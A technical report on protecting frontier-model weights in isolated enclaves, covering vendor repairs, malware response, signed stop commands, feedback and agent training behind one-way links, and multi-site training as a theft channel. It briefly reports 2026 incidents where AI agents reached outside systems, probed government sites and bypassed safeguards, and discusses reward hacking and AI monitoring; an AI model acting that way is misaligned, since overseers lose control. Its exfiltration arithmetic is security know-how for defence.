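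The Pentagon first told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers "may be deemed an acceptable risk". It later banned vendors from using staff based in China for this work. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) describes the new rules, which require logs that identify both the escort and the person escorted, and record every command and changed setting. These logs help investigators afterwards, but an escort still has to recognize a harmful command in time to stop it.

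It is safer for the site's own technicians to type the commands while the vendor's engineer advises them. The engineer has to be in the room or communicate in writing, because the SL5 draft's ban on cameras and microphones rules out a live call.

Visiting engineers should also leave their equipment outside. Nevo describes malware that copies itself from an engineer's computer to a USB stick, enters an isolated network on that stick, and carries stolen data out on the next stick. Cables can be dangerous too, since anyone can buy a USB cable with a hidden wireless transmitter for $180. The site should therefore own its diagnostic laptops and cables and never let them leave. The vendor's test programs can come in through the diode.

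A vendor can diagnose some problems on a duplicate system outside the cluster, which it can log in to freely. The duplicate has the same hardware and software but runs a public model in place of the protected one. This works best for software bugs and wrong settings. A duplicate can't reproduce a crack in one particular chip, and a small duplicate will miss faults that appear only at scale, like the storage problem that delayed Lablup's training.

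### How much longer repairs take

Classified and nuclear sites rarely publish repair times, so any estimate depends on assumptions. But practice elsewhere suggests that local repair is workable. NCSC advises that in some cases operators should let staff administer critical security controls only through physical access.

| Type of repair | With remote access | Without it | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
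| Swap a part that is in stock | 4 hours | 4 hours | None |
| Diagnose a fault from logs | 3 hours | 18 hours | Three rounds of review and reply |
| Bring in a specialist | 3 hours | 1.5 days | Travel, entry checks and escorts |
| Install an urgent firmware fix | 1 day | 4 days | Screening and testing |

These times are rough assumptions, not measurements, and assume that the specialist has already passed vetting.

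The delay hardly matters for routine failures. The average number of servers out of service equals the failures per day multiplied by the days each repair takes. With six failures a day and three-day repairs, 18 of the 12,500 servers would be out on average, and a few dozen spares would cover that comfortably. Thiergart and colleagues also want staff to inspect critical hardware before its first use, for example with X-rays and electrical tests. Staff should do this when the spares arrive, so that inspection doesn't delay repairs.

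Faults that stop the whole cluster are far more expensive. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour, 100,000 idle ones cost $4.8 million a day. The operator should therefore choose which specialists to keep on site based on which faults could stop the whole cluster. Faults in cooling, storage or the central network are more likely to do so than faults in individual accelerators.

### One intrusion from alarm to recovery

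Malware can enter an enclave inside a vendor's software update. The best-known attack of this kind is SolarWinds, which began in 2019 and which Nevo describes in the same interview. Attackers used the company's updates to install backdoors at 18,000 organizations, then chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion. The malware stayed dormant for about two weeks before contacting outside servers for instructions. The attackers directed each intrusion by hand and went undetected for about 14 months.

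The malware couldn't request instructions or send anything else out through an inward diode. It could still follow a plan written in advance, and the attacker might hide further instructions in files that enter the enclave later. But the attacker would never learn the results, which makes sabotage harder to direct.

In this example, the malware takes over one server's management controller and tries to change the firmware on other servers.

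A monitoring program inside the cluster detects the unauthorized firmware requests. If an outward diode carries the security logs, a team in another city sees the alarm at the same time. With only an inward diode, nobody outside learns of the alarm unless someone at the site calls them.

**Diagnosis.** Responders need to know which machines the malware has reached. They usually want full copies of memory, which have to stay inside, but much less data may be enough. Staff can compute a 32-byte hash of the firmware on each of the 12,500 servers. The complete list is 400 kB, which takes about two minutes to send out at 25 kilobits per second. Outside experts can compare it with a list of good versions and send in a better search tool. An intruder who controls a server can make it report a false hash, so staff should also read some firmware chips directly.

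**Containment.** Staff disconnect the management network and every outbound link, then isolate the affected racks. Cutting the power is quicker but erases evidence held only in memory, so they should save that evidence first unless the malware is doing damage or might be sending out the weights.

**Eradication.** Guo and Tomlinson explain that malware of this kind can live in a flash chip on the motherboard. Staff therefore need to rewrite that chip with a trusted copy of the firmware or replace the board. They also have to replace any passwords and keys the malware could have read. This work needs people at the machines whether or not a link exists.

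To recover, the team restarts training from a checkpoint made before the intrusion and watches the repaired machines closely. If nobody can tell when the intrusion began, the team may need a much older checkpoint. After review, the team can send hashes of the malware and a short description out of the cluster so that the vendor's other customers can search for it.

Outside experts can follow detection and some of the diagnosis if the only link is an outward diode, but they can't change anything. With only an inward diode, they can send in tools and instructions but can't see what happened. The on-site team must be able to contain an attack alone because it can't assume that outside help will arrive in time.

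### A stop command that gets no reply

Most remote commands are risky if the sender can't see the result. When restoring a database, for example, the sender needs to know how each step went before choosing the next. A stop command is less risky because sending it twice does no harm, and an unnecessary stop wastes computing time but doesn't reveal the weights.

The command is useful if the people on site are unreachable, have been deceived, or are themselves the attackers. The sender may also be able to confirm that it worked by checking an electricity meter outside the enclave. The meter would register a drop of tens of megawatts within seconds, and an intruder inside couldn't alter the reading.

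The difficulty is proving that the command is genuine. On a two-way link, the receiver can send a random number as a challenge. The sender combines it with a secret key, computes a hash and returns the result, which proves possession of the key without revealing it. Because the challenge is new each time, an old answer is worthless. Across an inward diode, the receiver can't send the challenge, so the command has to carry its own proof:

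1. The instruction comes from a short fixed list, such as "stop all training".
2. An identifier specifies which enclave should obey it.
3. A counter increases with each new command, and the receiver ignores any number it has already accepted or passed.
4. An expiry time, perhaps five minutes ahead, limits how long the command is valid.
5. A digital signature covers all of the above. The receiver checks it with a public key that staff installed by hand.

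The counter stops replays, but the receiver would still accept a command that an attacker intercepted before it arrived and released a month later, because the command's number is new to the receiver. The expiry time prevents this if the receiver has its own reliable clock.

Requiring two signatures would make it harder for one person to misuse the command but could delay an urgent stop. The NIST text on dual authorization quoted by Thiergart and colleagues tells organizations to consider this risk when safety requires an immediate response. A sensible compromise is to let one authorized person stop the cluster but require two people on site to restart it.

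The receiver should be a small, separate device that can cut power to the accelerators while leaving the cooling on. Management controllers would be a poor choice because attackers may control them. Guo and Tomlinson list weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked credentials and insecure interfaces that allow full remote access.

An attacker could also block a stop command by cutting the link. To guard against this, the device could require a signed "continue" message every few minutes and shut down the cluster if none arrives. But then a broken fiber would also shut down the cluster, and the idle accelerators would cost $200,000 an hour (arithmetic). Most operators would probably prefer the ordinary stop command and a guard who can reach the power switch.

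### Emergency links that normally stay disconnected

Another option is a two-way link that staff connect only in an emergency. NCSC similarly advises operators of industrial sites to enable connections only when needed. Outside vendors should go through a broker, an intermediate system that checks and records their access, so that they never connect directly to the equipment.

NCSC also recommends that all connections start from inside, which avoids leaving an entrance open to the internet. That rule isn't enough for an enclave, because an intruder already inside could start the connection. Keeping the cable unplugged is safer than disabling the connection in settings. Plugging it in should require two authorized people and a senior manager's approval, and a hardware timer should disconnect the link after a fixed period.

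A remote desktop session at 5 megabits per second can send out up to 2.25 GB an hour, so 20 one-hour sessions a year could carry out 45 GB, or 22.5 percent of the compact copy (calculated). Text-only sessions at 100 kilobits per second would send out at most 900 MB over the same 20 hours.

The log should record who approved the session, who connected the cable, when the session opened and closed, every command, and the total data sent. It should go to a separate machine that neither the vendor nor the affected systems can alter. In its summary of NCSC's principles, the law firm Alston & Bird lists emergency or "break-glass" access among the events that deserve particular attention in logs.

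If staff connect the link only in an emergency, an attacker who knows this has a reason to cause one. Malware could corrupt the storage system in a way that only its manufacturer can repair, then wait for staff to plug in the cable. The link would open just when staff are in a hurry and monitoring may be unreliable. Frequent small faults could also get staff used to connecting it.

Staff should treat an unexplained fault as a possible attack. Before connecting anything, they should isolate the faulty equipment from every machine that holds weights and remove its decryption keys. The vendor can then work on the isolated equipment, and staff can reinstall its software before reconnecting it to the cluster. If staff can't separate the equipment from the weights, the vendor's engineer has to come to the site.

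The SL5 draft's ban on external connections makes no exception for emergencies. Industrial rules don't settle whether it should, because industrial operators worry more about what enters their networks than about what leaves. US rules for nuclear plants, as explained in guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, require protection against attacks that alter data or software, deny access, disrupt operation or compromise confidentiality. An emergency link into an enclave creates all these risks, but only the theft of weights is impossible to reverse.

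### Staff on site or a cable in a drawer

Staffing the site around the clock costs less than a long outage. Adding one specialist each in security, storage and networking to every shift would take about 13 people, because each of the three posts must be covered 168 hours a week. At $400,000 per person, they would cost $5.2 million a year, slightly more than one day with all 100,000 accelerators idle.

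An emergency link might still save a day when a rare fault needs a distant expert. Doing so once a year would save $4.8 million. If the weights cost $200 million to produce, a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the yearly chance of theft would cancel that saving. The acceptable increase is smaller because this figure leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model.

For a large cluster, on-site staff are therefore usually the better choice. A small site loses less in an outage but needs almost as many people to cover every shift, so the case for a remote-access link is stronger there. Either site can shorten the wait for rare specialists by vetting several from each vendor in advance, although the SL5 draft would require rescreening every 13 months for those with the highest clearance.

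NCSC also asks operators to consider whether a connection would make them dependent on outside services, and whether they have tested working without it. Staff who can always call the manufacturer may never learn to repair the equipment themselves. A site that keeps an emergency link should practice handling a serious failure without using it.

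## Can human feedback and agent training run behind the boundary?

Human feedback and agent training can run behind the boundary, but only if the developer brings in most of what the model learns from. Neither works over a one-way link, because training depends on the responses to what the model sends out. An agent in training needs a response every few seconds, whereas a site can go weeks without contacting a pump manufacturer.

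### Two loops with very different traffic

Human feedback teaches a model which answers people prefer. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, a rater reads both and picks the better one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the chosen one more likely. The updated model then writes the next pairs.

In agent training, the model works in an environment, a program that responds to its actions. The environment might be a website or a computer with faulty software on it. The model types a command or clicks a button, sees the result and chooses its next action. After perhaps a hundred steps, a scoring program checks whether the task succeeded, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely.

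The table compares an illustrative load for each, with raters and environments outside the enclave. The rates and times are calculated.

| | Human feedback | Agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 100,000 comparisons a week, each of two 4 kB answers | 10,000 environments, each receiving a 1 kB action every 10 seconds |
| Average outward rate | 11 kbit/s | 8 Mbit/s |
| Time for all 2 TB at that rate | 48 years | 23 days |
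| Time for 200 GB | 4.8 years | 2.3 days |
| Delay it can tolerate | Days | Seconds |

The feedback would use about 42 percent of RAND's example limit, which is 5 percent of the weights a year. The agents would use more than 300 times that limit, and only 31 of the 10,000 environments would fit under it.

Feedback can also travel in batches. A week of comparisons is 800 MB, which staff could send in one transfer or carry out on a disk. The judgments can return through an inward diode. Batches don't work for agents because each action depends on the last reply. At 10 seconds a step, a task of 100 steps takes about 17 minutes. If actions were sent out once a day, the same task would take 100 days, and running more environments in parallel wouldn't shorten it.

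### Raters inside, or fewer answers outside

An operator who wants to keep all answers behind the boundary can move the raters there too. Two 4 kB answers come to about 1,300 words, so a careful comparison might take six minutes. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons a week would occupy 250 people full-time.

Under the SL5 draft, the raters could work in a protected office on the wider SL5 Network. The answers would still cross the enclave's capped link, and the company would have to vet or escort 250 people who never handle the weights. Specialists would be even harder to move, because a cardiologist who rates medical answers for two hours a week is unlikely to accept months of vetting and a commute to the protected office.

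The alternative is to send out fewer answers. Many comparisons teach the model little because one answer is obviously better, so the developer can send only the pairs it finds hardest to rank. Ten thousand pairs a week come to 80 MB, which would take about seven hours to send at 25 kilobits per second. Reading each pair for a minute before release would take 167 hours a week, the work of about four people. As with other exports, this review won't catch data hidden in the wording.

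Some feedback needs no outward flow. People outside the boundary can write good answers themselves, or compare answers from a weaker model that the developer is willing to risk losing, and send the results in. This works well for general preferences such as tone and clarity. It can't correct mistakes that only the protected model makes, because nobody outside has seen them.

### Replacing the rater with a model

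A reward model is a second model trained to predict raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. The reward model can then score millions of new answers inside the enclave, so one batch of human judgments may last for weeks.

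The reward model's scores become less reliable as training continues. Suppose raters slightly preferred longer answers. A model trained against the reward model may learn to write answers far longer than any the raters saw. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns high rewards without achieving what the developer intended. The usual remedy is to collect new judgments on the model's current answers, so even with a reward model, batches of answers must still occasionally be sent out to raters.

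The developer can also have a general-purpose model compare the answers by following written instructions. Anthropic described such a method in 2022, using a list of principles it called a constitution. If the grading model runs inside the enclave, no answers have to leave.

AI feedback also costs much less than human feedback. Reading 100,000 pairs means processing about 200 million tokens, which would cost at most $1,000 at the price RAND gave in 2024 for running a model. Human raters would need 10,000 hours for the same pairs, which would cost $300,000 at $30 an hour (both costs are calculated).

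An AI grader may share the blind spots of the model it grades, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data. If poisoned data has given the grader a hidden bias, that bias will pass into every model it helps to train. People therefore still need to check a sample of its grades. A random sample of 1,000 comparisons is enough to estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, how often the grader agrees with human raters. That sample is 8 MB and would take 43 minutes to send out at 25 kilobits per second. For most developers, AI feedback with a weekly human check is probably the best fit for a narrow link.

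### What stale answers cost

If judgments come back after a week, the model has changed in the meantime, and it would no longer write quite the same answers. Training on answers from an earlier version is called off-policy training. The program can correct for the change by giving each old answer a weight:

w = π_new(answer) / π_old(answer)

Here π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions give to the whole answer. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If the new version makes each of 1,000 tokens 0.1 percent less likely, w falls to 0.37. If it makes each token 1 percent less likely, w falls to 0.00004, and the answer has almost no influence.

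Other answers have become more likely and get large weights, so a few of them dominate the result. When the logarithm of w follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the useful share of the data is about e^(−s²). The figures below are calculated from that formula.

| Spread of the weights (s) | Useful share | Value of 100,000 old answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 78,000 fresh ones |
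| 1 | 37% | 37,000 fresh ones |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1,800 fresh ones |

Many training programs limit the weights so that a few unusual answers don't change the model drastically, but the model then learns less from the answers on which the two versions differ most.

Human comparisons stay useful for longer than the table suggests if the developer uses them to train a reward model. The judgment that one answer is better than another remains true whichever model wrote the answers, so the program doesn't need to weight it. Old comparisons mainly become less relevant, because they contain little information about new kinds of mistakes.

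Agent rollouts are more sensitive to staleness, because the program uses them to adjust the model directly. Some staleness is unavoidable even inside one building. If a task takes an hour and the program updates the weights every few minutes, the model that trains on the result is many updates ahead of the one that began the task. The number and size of those updates matter more than the elapsed time.

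Before settling on a schedule, a developer can measure how much delayed feedback harms training. It could train two copies of a small model, one on fresh judgments and one on judgments held back for a week, then compare the results. If the difference is small, a weekly batch is enough.

### Bringing the environments inside

Moving the environments inside the boundary removes both the delay and the outward traffic, and the hardware is affordable. If each environment needs two processor cores and 8 GB of memory, 10,000 of them would fit on about 160 ordinary 128-core servers, compared with the 12,500 accelerator servers in the cluster from earlier examples. Even if every reply is a 200 kB screenshot, the replies would total only 1.6 gigabits per second, which an internal network can easily carry (all figures are calculated).

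The SL5 draft makes this harder for coding agents, because a Weight Enclave may run only tested, signed code, and an agent learning to program writes new code at every step. Under the rules Thiergart and colleagues propose, coding environments would presumably have to run on the wider SL5 Network. The agents' actions would then have to cross the enclave's capped link, and at 8 megabits per second they would far exceed any cap that protects the illustrative model.

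Some environments avoid this problem. A simulated online shop is a finished program that the company can test and sign, and an agent's clicks are only input to it, so the shop could run in the enclave. Coding environments could go in a separate sealed area whose only fast link is to the enclave. An intruder could copy the weights into that area but couldn't easily get them any further. The area would need the same guards and shielding as the enclave. The draft doesn't describe such an arrangement.

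Agents can also send less data. A coding agent could write one 5 kB program that performs 50 steps, which is a tenth of the data in 50 separate 1 kB actions. But the agent would then get no practice reacting to unexpected results partway through, which is a large part of what agent training is for.

The developer has to contain the agents wherever the environments run. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and for software that an attacker could take over through a model's outputs. It says it designed its network controls so that compromising one component doesn't by itself open a route to the internet.

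OpenAI also runs detectors on the model's internal activity at every token it produces. Such detectors have to run beside the weights, so they belong in the enclave. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing being monitored. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The alert could be a few hundred bytes and fit through almost any capped link.

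Environments also change constantly. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer on why his company couldn't simply disconnect its models. He wrote that training runs need many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers continually create, change and test environments.

A diode can bring in the new versions, but checking them takes work. If 2,000 researchers each change one environment a day and each change takes half an hour to review, the reviews take 1,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 125 people on eight-hour days. The SL5 draft has looser code review rules for confined environments outside the Weight Enclave, which would avoid much of this work.

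### Recorded, simulated and live websites

Agents that use the web are harder to move inside the boundary than agents that write code, because a developer can't reproduce the whole internet there. It can bring in a saved copy of some pages and run a search engine inside the boundary that answers queries from that copy. A billion pages at 100 kB each come to 100 TB, which would take about 22 hours to transfer over a 10 gigabit-per-second diode (arithmetic).

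OpenAI has built something similar. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI's agents now train with browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments that have no connection to the live internet. The agents browse an "offline world" of indexed and cached web material.

A recording of a website is good enough for reading but poor for interactive tasks. If an agent types a new query into an airline's booking page, the recording contains a reply only if someone saved one. A working copy of the site can answer new queries from its own database of invented flights and customers. The developer can also reset the copy so that every attempt starts from the same state, and no bookings reach a real airline.

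Building copies of websites by hand is slow, so a developer might have a language model imitate a site by generating a page for each click. This can cover far more sites, but the pages may be inconsistent, such as showing an empty basket after the agent has added an item.

| Outside resource | Replacement inside | What the replacement lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tools and packages | The same programs, with a local mirror | Packages nobody brought in |
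| Reference pages and news | Recorded pages with a local search engine | Recent changes and pages nobody saved |
| Shops, booking sites and office software | Working copies with invented accounts | Oddities of the real sites |
| People whom the agent writes to | A second model playing a customer or colleague | Much of the variety of real people |
| Another company's AI model or data service | A licensed copy or recorded replies | Anything the license or recording leaves out |
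| Laboratory equipment | A simulation, or equipment on site | Results the simulation can't predict |

An agent can also learn bad habits from errors in a simulated environment. If a simulated shop marks an order as paid before the agent has paid, the agent may learn to skip the payment. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools. Developers would also need to remove or repair offline environments with such flaws.

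Live tools would have to share whatever outward bandwidth the enclave is allowed. A 25 kilobit-per-second link could carry about 31 search queries per second at 100 bytes each. That would let each of 10,000 agents send a query roughly every five minutes, but would leave nothing for telemetry, test results or anything else. A cap limits only how much data leaves. One short request can place an order, send a message or attack a badly protected website, so an operator who allows live tools also needs a filter that checks what each request would do.

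### What stopped in 2026, and what restarted

In 2026, agents that AI developers were testing reached systems outside their test environments several times. The restrictions that followed offer some evidence of how much training agents to use tools depends on outside links.

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped every run in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored code execution fairly quickly, by a more limited and secure route, while other work had to wait for individual review. Code execution may have been easier to restore because, unlike using a live website, it doesn't require contact with an outside party.

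OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the kind of training that includes both loops, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18 and restarted on August 28.

At that stage OpenAI had reduced its training systems' outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An enclave could do without these connections, since all three functions can run inside it.

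In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months after another incident, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced the change on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

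The quick restart suggests that live internet access is useful but not necessary for most agent training. Engadget reports that, according to OpenAI, neither training nor "most evaluation" needs it. But OpenAI plans to allow broader access again once its safeguards justify it, so it presumably expects some benefit from the live web. UNN, citing TechCrunch, reports that nobody yet knows how well training on cached pages works compared with training on the open internet.

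Testing may depend on live sites more than training does. On October 9, Anthropic extended its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune reports that Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others. An agent that performs well on a copied website may still fail on the real one, and a developer has to test it on the real one to find out. The developer could test a released model on live sites from outside the enclave and send the failures in through a diode, but testing an unreleased model this way would mean moving its weights out of the enclave or opening a link to the internet.

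Barring models from the internet is also a smaller step than cutting off the cluster. A model can train on cached pages while researchers log in from another city to start runs and read results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that truly separating data centers from the internet would mean placing research teams inside them, wherever those are. According to UNN's account of his remarks, he called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone.

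## Can one model be trained across several sites?

Several sites can train one model together, but none of them can have an inbound-only boundary of its own, because each has to send its weight updates to the others and receive theirs. The newest methods need hundreds of times less traffic than the standard method, but the links they use could still carry the illustrative model out in hours or days. A developer can copy a website into an enclave fairly cheaply, but to include a second data center, it has to extend the boundary around both sites and the link between them.

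Developers consider training across sites because one site may not have enough electricity or chips. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lists energy and infrastructure among the limits on centralized clusters. Google's researchers want to use chips that would otherwise sit idle in distant data centers.

### Why every site needs the others' gradients

In data-parallel training, each site holds a complete copy of the model and works on a different share of the data. One step goes as follows:

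1. Each site runs its share of the text through the model and measures the errors in the predictions.
2. From those errors it computes a gradient, which contains a proposed change to every weight.
3. The sites average their gradients.
4. Every site applies the same average, so all the copies stay identical.

The averaging step normally uses an operation called all-reduce, which leaves every participant with the combined total of everyone's numbers. In a common version, the N sites form a ring and cut the gradient into N pieces. In each round, every site passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to that piece. After N − 1 rounds each site holds one finished piece, and another N − 1 rounds take the finished pieces to everyone. Each site therefore sends 2(N − 1) pieces, each 1/N of the gradient:

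D = 2(N − 1)/N × G

Each site sends an amount of data D, which equals the gradient size G when there are two sites and approaches 2G as the number of sites grows.

The illustrative model's gradient takes up 2 TB at 2 bytes per number. If a step takes 10 seconds, each of two sites has to send and receive 1.6 terabits per second. With eight sites, each sends 2.8 terabits per second (both rates are calculated). The weights are the same size as the gradient, so a link fast enough for two-site training can also carry a full copy of the weights out of a site every 10 seconds.

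No site can start the next step until the average arrives, so slow links leave the chips idle. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agora* that one exchange over a home internet connection would take tens of minutes for a model with billions of parameters, while a step in a data center can take less than a second.

### Exchanging updates less often

Google researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, then compares its weights with those it started from. The sites average these differences and treat the average as a gradient in an outer update with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

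Suppose a weight starts at 0.500, and after 500 steps one site has moved it to 0.520 and another to 0.540. The average change is 0.030. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the first outer update applies 70 percent of that change, or 0.021, and then adds 90 percent of the 0.021 as momentum. Both sites resume training from about 0.540.

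With two sites, exchanging updates every 500 steps reduces the illustrative model's average outgoing traffic per site from 1.6 terabits to 3.2 gigabits per second (arithmetic). However, DiLoCo sends each update all at once, so the chips will wait unless the link is much faster than that average rate. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the model into fragments, synchronizes them at different times, and lets training continue while a fragment is in transit. This makes the peaks much lower without changing the total traffic.

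Compressing each number in the update from 16 bits to 4 reduces the total from 3.2 gigabits per second to 0.8. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that this raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model on held-out data by only 0.09 percent. Compressing to 2 bits raised the loss by 32 percent, which they considered unacceptable.

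Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) nevertheless trained a model with 2-bit updates. Their method sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values and adds the rest to the next round's update, so small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. This averages about 0.22 bits per parameter, so one update for the illustrative model would be 27 GB (calculated).

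Other recent methods are designed to remove the waiting. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central synchronizer collects fragments of the model from whichever groups of machines are ready and sends back updated ones, while every group keeps training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes a method that lets the copies of the model differ slightly instead of synchronizing them exactly. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which each copy exchanges a small selection of its parameter values with a few others. They report better results with less communication than the decentralized methods they compared it with, which send the full model.

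### How well it works

The models in these experiments have grown quickly. According to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026), the original DiLoCo tests used models of 60 to 400 million parameters, and a related method called Photon reached 7 billion across up to five sites. The largest model in the table has 72 billion parameters, a fourteenth of the illustrative model's size.

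| Test | Parameters | Where it ran | Steps between full exchanges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 3 supercomputers on two continents | 100 | Clearly worse than training on one machine |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of chips | 100 | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 24 | About as fast as in one data center |
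| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants | 30 | Close to older models trained centrally |

The INTELLECT-1 figures come from Lidin and colleagues. In their own run, the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time, with each participant's upload speed limited to 110 megabits per second.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth than ordinary data-parallel training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated eight data centers training a model of 5 billion parameters with one-second steps. To keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, ordinary data-parallel training needed 198 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 with 4-bit updates.

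*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the work, reports that the 12-billion-parameter run used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second and finished more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. But the technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a real large-scale project would have reserved more bandwidth in advance.

The evidence is mixed on how much training across sites lowers a model's quality. In Google's tests, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained ones. Palanciyan and colleagues found a much larger gap between a model trained across three sites, which reached a perplexity of 34.7, and the same model trained on one machine, which reached 28.2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower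 is better. A two-site run did worse, at 37.5, and took 19.8 hours instead of 5.7. Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that training across sites is useful for pooling scattered computing time but doesn't yet compete with a single cluster.

Several differences could explain this. Google used larger models and exchanged a fragment at every step, so it synchronized the whole model every 24 steps instead of every 100. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that, for the same amount of computing, DiLoCo's results get worse as the number of sites or local steps increases. The 500-step schedule in the worked example may therefore reduce quality too much. A developer who exchanged full updates every 24 steps instead would need 67 gigabits per second for the illustrative model (arithmetic).

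Lidin and colleagues' model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6 percent against 84.3. The comparison is hard to interpret because Llama 2 is an old model that was trained on different data, and nearly twice as much of it. The results suggest that training over ordinary internet links can produce a respectable model, but not that it would work as well at the frontier.

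### Less traffic is still enough for theft

For two sites, a simple formula gives the time an intruder would need to send out the weights at the average rate of the legitimate traffic:

T = H × s × 16 / b

H is the number of steps between exchanges, s is the length of a step in seconds, and b is the number of bits sent per parameter. The 16 is the number of bits used to store each weight. All figures in the table are calculated from the formula for the illustrative model with 10-second steps.

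| Exchange | Average rate from each site | Time for all 2 TB | Time for 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per parameter | 1.6 Tbit/s | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Every 24 steps, 16 bits | 67 Gbit/s | 4 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 3.2 Gbit/s | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 0.8 Gbit/s | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| Every 500 steps, largest 1 in 64 values | 44 Mbit/s | 4.2 days | 10 hours |

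The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula because updates, unlike test scores or short answers, grow with the weights. A larger model therefore gets no extra protection from a cap.

Under RAND's example limit of 5 percent of the weights a year, even the 27 GB update would take about 100 days to send, longer than a 90-day training run. The last row of the table is optimistic, because Lidin and colleagues tested that compression with 30 steps between exchanges, not 500.

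The links in the real experiments were also fast enough for someone to steal the weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, a thief could copy out Google's 12-billion-parameter model in 38 to 96 seconds at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and the 72-billion-parameter model in under three hours at 110 megabits per second (both times calculated). Theft didn't matter to Lidin and colleagues, who published their weights anyway.

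Inspecting the traffic wouldn't help much, because legitimate messages can consist of weights. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of machines sends its current parameters and gets updated ones back, so a complete copy of the model crosses the link every 24 steps. Someone who could read the traffic for four minutes would have the illustrative model without breaking into either site. When the messages contain only changes to the weights, an eavesdropper with an old checkpoint could apply them to keep it nearly up to date.

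Failures add another bulk flow, because a group that rejoins after a long interruption needs a recent copy of the weights and the optimizer's values from another group. Douillard, Rush and colleagues put this copy at three times the size of the model's parameters, or 6 TB for the illustrative model at 2 bytes per parameter.

### Arrangements that only look one-way

A ring all-reduce already sends data in one direction around the ring. Three diodes could therefore connect three sites, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, with repair packets to replace lost data. No cable would carry traffic both ways, but B could still send data to A through C. Each site would also have a fast outward link, which an intruder there could use to send the weights to the next site.

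Shared storage has the same weakness. In Lidin and colleagues' run, each participant uploaded its update to cloud storage and downloaded the others' updates from there, without connecting to them directly. An operator could copy this design with an outward diode and an inward diode at each site. That would solve the problem of missing acknowledgments, but updates would still have to leave each site.

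One site could also send updates to another and receive nothing back, which would give the receiving site a true inbound-only boundary. But the sender would get no information about the receiver's changes to the model, so its own copy would drift from the receiver's and its updates would become less useful. Palanciyan and colleagues' system rejects any update computed from an outdated copy, because it could make the average worse. If a courier brought the sender fresh weights once a week, the sender would take about 60,000 steps between deliveries (arithmetic), 600 times as many as in Palanciyan and colleagues' quality test. Each delivery would also take a full copy of the weights out of the protected site.

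Reinforcement learning seems more promising because it splits the work between machines that run the model to produce rollouts and machines that use those rollouts to adjust the weights. Suppose a remote site produces a million rollouts a day, each 10,000 tokens long. At 4 bytes per token, they come to 40 GB, which would take 32 seconds to enter the training site through a 10 gigabit-per-second diode. Adding the probability of each token, which the training program needs to correct for rollouts coming from an older version of the model, might double that.

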